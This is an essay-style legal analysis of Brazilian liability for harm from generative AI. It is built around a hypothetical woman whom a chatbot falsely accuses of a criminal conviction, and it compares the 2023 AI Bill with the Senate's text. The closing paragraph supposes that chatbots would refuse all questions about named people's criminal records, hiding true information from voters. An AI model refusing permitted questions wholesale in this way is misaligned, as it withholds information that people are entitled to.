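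Under the risk clause, Helena will argue that a system which answers millions of questions, and sometimes makes up facts about real people, will eventually accuse an innocent person. The provider will reply that most people use the system to draft emails. Souza says a claimant could invoke strict liability because the service was "defective or risky", but he doesn't claim that running a chatbot is always risky by its nature.

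The other half of that phrase points to the Consumer Code, which probably gives Helena her best claim. Souza argues that a company which markets a generative AI tool to consumers may be strictly liable if the tool defames someone, just as it would be for any other defective service. Because Helena never used the chatbot, she would also need to rely on Article 17, which protects bystanders.

The provider may object that a free chatbot is not a paid service. Helena can answer that the company earns money from its users in other ways. The provider may also point to the on-screen warning that answers can be wrong. That warning might lower what a user can expect, but Helena never saw it, and she could legitimately expect a stranger's software not to invent a criminal record for her.

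Helena must still prove that she lost the job because of the answer. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio who co-edited the 2019 book containing Souza and Oliveira's chapter, discusses a much harder version of this problem in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (2026). The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, pleading both strict liability for a defective product and negligence. Mulholland asks how far text generated by probabilistic sampling can count as the cause of another person's autonomous act. In Helena's case, the causal link is fairly short because the owner asked a factual question, believed the answer and acted on it.

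Souza also expects courts to consider whether the output was foreseeable or preventable, and whether weak safeguards contributed to it, which is less helpful to Helena. Judges ask the same questions when deciding whether a company was careless. The answers can also help to decide whether a service was as safe as people may expect, which is presumably what Souza means. But if the provider can escape liability simply by proving that it took sensible precautions, Helena's claim again depends on fault, even if the court doesn't call it that.

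### Why Article 19 may not protect the provider

The provider would probably first cite Article 19 of the Internet Bill of Rights, which makes a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeys a court order to remove the post. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held the article partly unconstitutional, but according to Souza it kept the rule in force for defamation. So if the owner had read the accusation in an Instagram post, Helena could have sued whoever wrote it at once, but she could have claimed from Instagram only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove the post.

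Souza thinks this rule may not cover chatbots. A social network helps publish other people's words, whereas a chatbot's text comes from the company's own system, often after very little prompting. He says claimants may therefore argue that the text is the company's own speech, or the operation of its product. If so, there is no third party and Article 19 doesn't apply. His account of the 2025 ruling doesn't suggest that the court decided this point.

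The argument is a good one for Helena because the owner asked an open question and the accusation came from the chatbot. It would be much weaker if a user had asked for a fake news story in which Helena sells stolen medicine, because the provider could then say, with some justification, that the user was the author. Souza's remark about minimal prompting suggests that the user's contribution matters, but he doesn't say how large it must be for Article 19 to apply.

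The same words can also fall under both rules. If the owner pastes the chatbot's answer into a Facebook post, Facebook is hosting a user's content and keeps its protection, while the chatbot's provider may still be liable for the original answer. If Facebook's own chatbot wrote the answer, Facebook is both the host and the provider.

If the provider lost the protection of Article 19, Helena could sue without first getting a removal order, but the provider would be liable only if she won under one of the two codes.

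### What the Senate did to the 2023 bill

The AI Bill originally had a clearer rule. A committee of jurists drafted it, and Pacheco (2023), then president of the Senate, introduced it as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. According to Mulholland's account of its liability articles, the bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems strictly liable for the harm those systems caused. For all other systems, it presumed the company was at fault unless the company proved it had not been careless. The Consumer Code continued to govern harm in consumer relations.

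The Senate replaced this scheme. It approved a new text on 10 December 2024, after the bill had attracted almost 200 amendments and the parties had reached a deal in committee, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. Mulholland reproduces the three articles that matter most:

- Article 35 leaves harm in consumer relations to the Consumer Code.
- Article 36 leaves other harm to the Civil Code and special laws. In deciding which liability regime applies, the judge must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, and whether the law already has a regime for the kind of party involved.
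- Article 37 reverses the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome.

Whether the change matters to Helena depends on who was using the AI system. In a second version of the example, a pharmacy chain uses its own AI tool to screen job applicants. In a third, a wholesaler uses an internal assistant, rated below high risk, to check a supplier's staff.

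| What accused Helena | 2023 version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer chatbot | Strict liability under the Consumer Code | The same |
| The chain's screening tool, if high-risk | Strict liability | The judge chooses, taking account of risk and autonomy |
| The wholesaler's assistant | Presumed fault | The judge chooses, and fault is more likely |

In the last row, if the judge chooses fault-based liability but reverses the burden of proof under Article 37, the wholesaler has to prove that it was careful, which is close to what presumed fault would have required. The Senate's biggest change is in the middle row, where it replaced a fixed rule with a decision by the judge.

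None of this is law yet. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and wanted an agreement with the Senate first (O Dia, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

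*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reported that the bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still placed it in the Chamber on 5 November. No news of a vote has followed, so as of early December 2026 the deputies can still rewrite the liability articles.

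### Souza's reading and the bill's text

Souza accepts that the Senate's text keeps the existing division between fault and strict liability. He nevertheless sees "a subtle but significant shift", because judges could use a system's risk category to decide which of the two applies. High-risk or systemic-risk systems would be more likely to bring strict liability, and general-use or low-risk ones might get the ordinary negligence standard. (Systemic risk is the bill's term for the possible harm that general-purpose and generative AI may do to fundamental rights.)

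The text partly supports this. Article 36 goes further than Souza in one respect, because it requires the judge to consider the level of risk unless another law provides otherwise. But risk is one of several factors, and the article sets no consequence for any level of it. A judge could find the chain's screening tool high-risk and, after weighing the other factors, still require proof of fault.

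The list of factors also appears only in the article on the Civil Code, not in Article 35, and the Consumer Code already imposes strict liability. So a low risk rating shouldn't move a consumer chatbot to the negligence standard, although Souza's sentence about general-use systems could give that impression. In Helena's original case, proving that its chatbot was low-risk wouldn't help the provider against a claim under the Consumer Code.

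Under Article 37, a judge who finds that one of its conditions exists "shall reverse" (*inverterá*) the burden of proof. Souza is too cautious when he writes that courts "may" reverse it where opacity prevents the victim from establishing causation. The victim's disadvantage is enough, and the reversal can cover any element of liability, including fault. An individual suing an AI company will often be at a disadvantage, so Helena might not have to show that the system was opaque. Mulholland complains that the bill has no criteria for deciding when proof has become too burdensome. She fears that victims who can afford technical experts will do better.

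Mulholland reads the same articles almost the opposite way from Souza. In her view, the Senate abandoned risk-based liability and only restated the obvious, since the two codes would apply anyway. Yet she acknowledges that risk survives as an unsystematic criterion. Souza slightly overstates the link between high risk and strict liability, and Mulholland slightly understates it. The bill requires judges to consider risk but doesn't specify how much it should count, so the outcome would depend on how they used it.

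### Developers, distributors and deployers

Suppose one firm developed the model that produced the false conviction, a cloud company distributed it, and the pharmacy chain deployed it to screen applicants. Souza explains that under the bill each can be accountable according to its role and what it knew about the system's use. He expects courts to consider each company's diligence, its efforts to reduce risk and its degree of control.

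On those criteria, the chain has a weak defence because it chose to let an AI system report on applicants' criminal records and could have asked Helena about the conviction before rejecting her. The developer could be liable if it knew that the model generated false claims about people and gave no warning. The distributor probably has the best defence, unless it knew about the screening and had been told of the problem. Under strict liability, diligence shouldn't decide whether Helena receives compensation, though it could reasonably affect how the companies later divide the cost.

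The 2023 version made companies strictly liable "in the measure of their participation" in the harm. Mulholland prefers this to the Civil Code's general rules because it at least recognised that many parties can contribute to one injury. But the rule could have left Helena worse off. Suppose her loss is R$60,000, all three companies are liable, and the court puts the developer's share at 60 percent. If the developer is abroad and has no assets in Brazil, she collects R$24,000 from the other two. Under the Civil Code's joint liability, she could collect the full R$60,000 from those two, which would then have to pursue the developer for its share.

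The 2023 article also required full compensation, so a court might have used the shares only to divide that compensation among the companies. But the wording would have let the companies' lawyers argue otherwise.

### A São Paulo judgment about a voice

Mulholland describes a case from October 2024 in which the São Paulo Court of Justice dealt with AI output. A professional announcer claimed that an association of shopkeepers at a shopping centre had used his voice in an advertisement without permission. The association replied that the voice was artificial and came from Microsoft's Azure software. The trial judge thought this was enough to dismiss the claim.

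The appeal court disagreed. It reasoned that generative AI draws on existing human expression, including the voices of people who never consented, so a business that uses a commercial AI tool still has a duty of care. It annulled the judgment and ordered an expert to compare the voices. This gave the announcer a chance to prove his case, but the court did not award him compensation.

Helena could use the judgment against a company that says "the AI did it". It doesn't establish strict liability, because a duty of care is a fault-based concept, and it concerned the business that used the tool, not the company that made it. The judgment qualifies Souza's remark a year later that current case law does not directly address AI-generated content, though he may have meant the Supreme Court, whose decisions he had just been discussing.

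Mulholland thinks the case confirms that judges are filling a gap that legislation should have filled. Tepedino and Silva mostly think the existing codes are adequate, and the case could also support that view, since the court used general principles to reject a bad defence.

### How much strict liability?

A rule that made companies strictly liable for all harm from AI would be simple. Helena would not need to know whether the system was high-risk, or whether she counted as a consumer. Companies would have a reason to prevent harm even when a victim could not prove carelessness, and the businesses that profit from the system would pay for the harm it causes.

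Mulholland uses much of this reasoning, but she defends strict liability only for higher-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. She argues that the 2023 scheme would have pushed companies to assess risks in advance and document their decisions. She suspects that its removal served economic interests opposed to stricter liability, but her evidence is the content of the new text, and a wish to preserve the existing codes would also explain that. She also cites the European AI Act as a model of regulation by risk level. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Act uses risk levels to impose duties on companies, not to decide who compensates victims.

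An earlier Brazilian AI bill, 21-A/2020, made fault-based liability the default. In October 2021 a group of jurists objected in an open letter to the Senate that this put victims' right to compensation at risk. The case for requiring fault is stronger in some settings than in others. A university that builds a small research tool, tests it properly and warns its users has done what the law can reasonably require. Making it pay for every error might discourage it from releasing the tool.

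There is a further reason for caution when the harm comes from speech. Souza recalls that when the Supreme Court struck down the dictatorship's Press Law in 2009, it held that disproportionate liability rules are incompatible with democratic values. He doesn't apply the ruling to chatbots, but a provider's lawyer surely would. Helena's lawyer could answer that nobody needs to hear about a conviction that never happened, but a provider facing strict liability may also suppress information about real convictions.

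Souza's worries about the AI Bill make this question more pressing. He reports criticism of its vague definitions and possible chilling effect on expression, and describes its high-risk category as broad and ambiguous. He also mentions concern that regulators could have too much discretion and enforce the law for political reasons, and that labelling rules might cover parody, art and activism as well as malicious deepfakes. But he welcomes an amendment that prevents the bill's concept of "information integrity" from becoming a basis for censorship.

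He makes these criticisms separately from his argument about liability, but they affect it. If risk level influences who must pay damages without proof of fault, a vague risk category leaves a company unsure how much it could lose by letting its AI system answer a question. For a general-purpose chatbot that people also use for hiring, the easiest precaution may be to refuse every question about a named person's criminal record. That would protect Helena, but it would also keep voters from learning about a mayoral candidate's real conviction.
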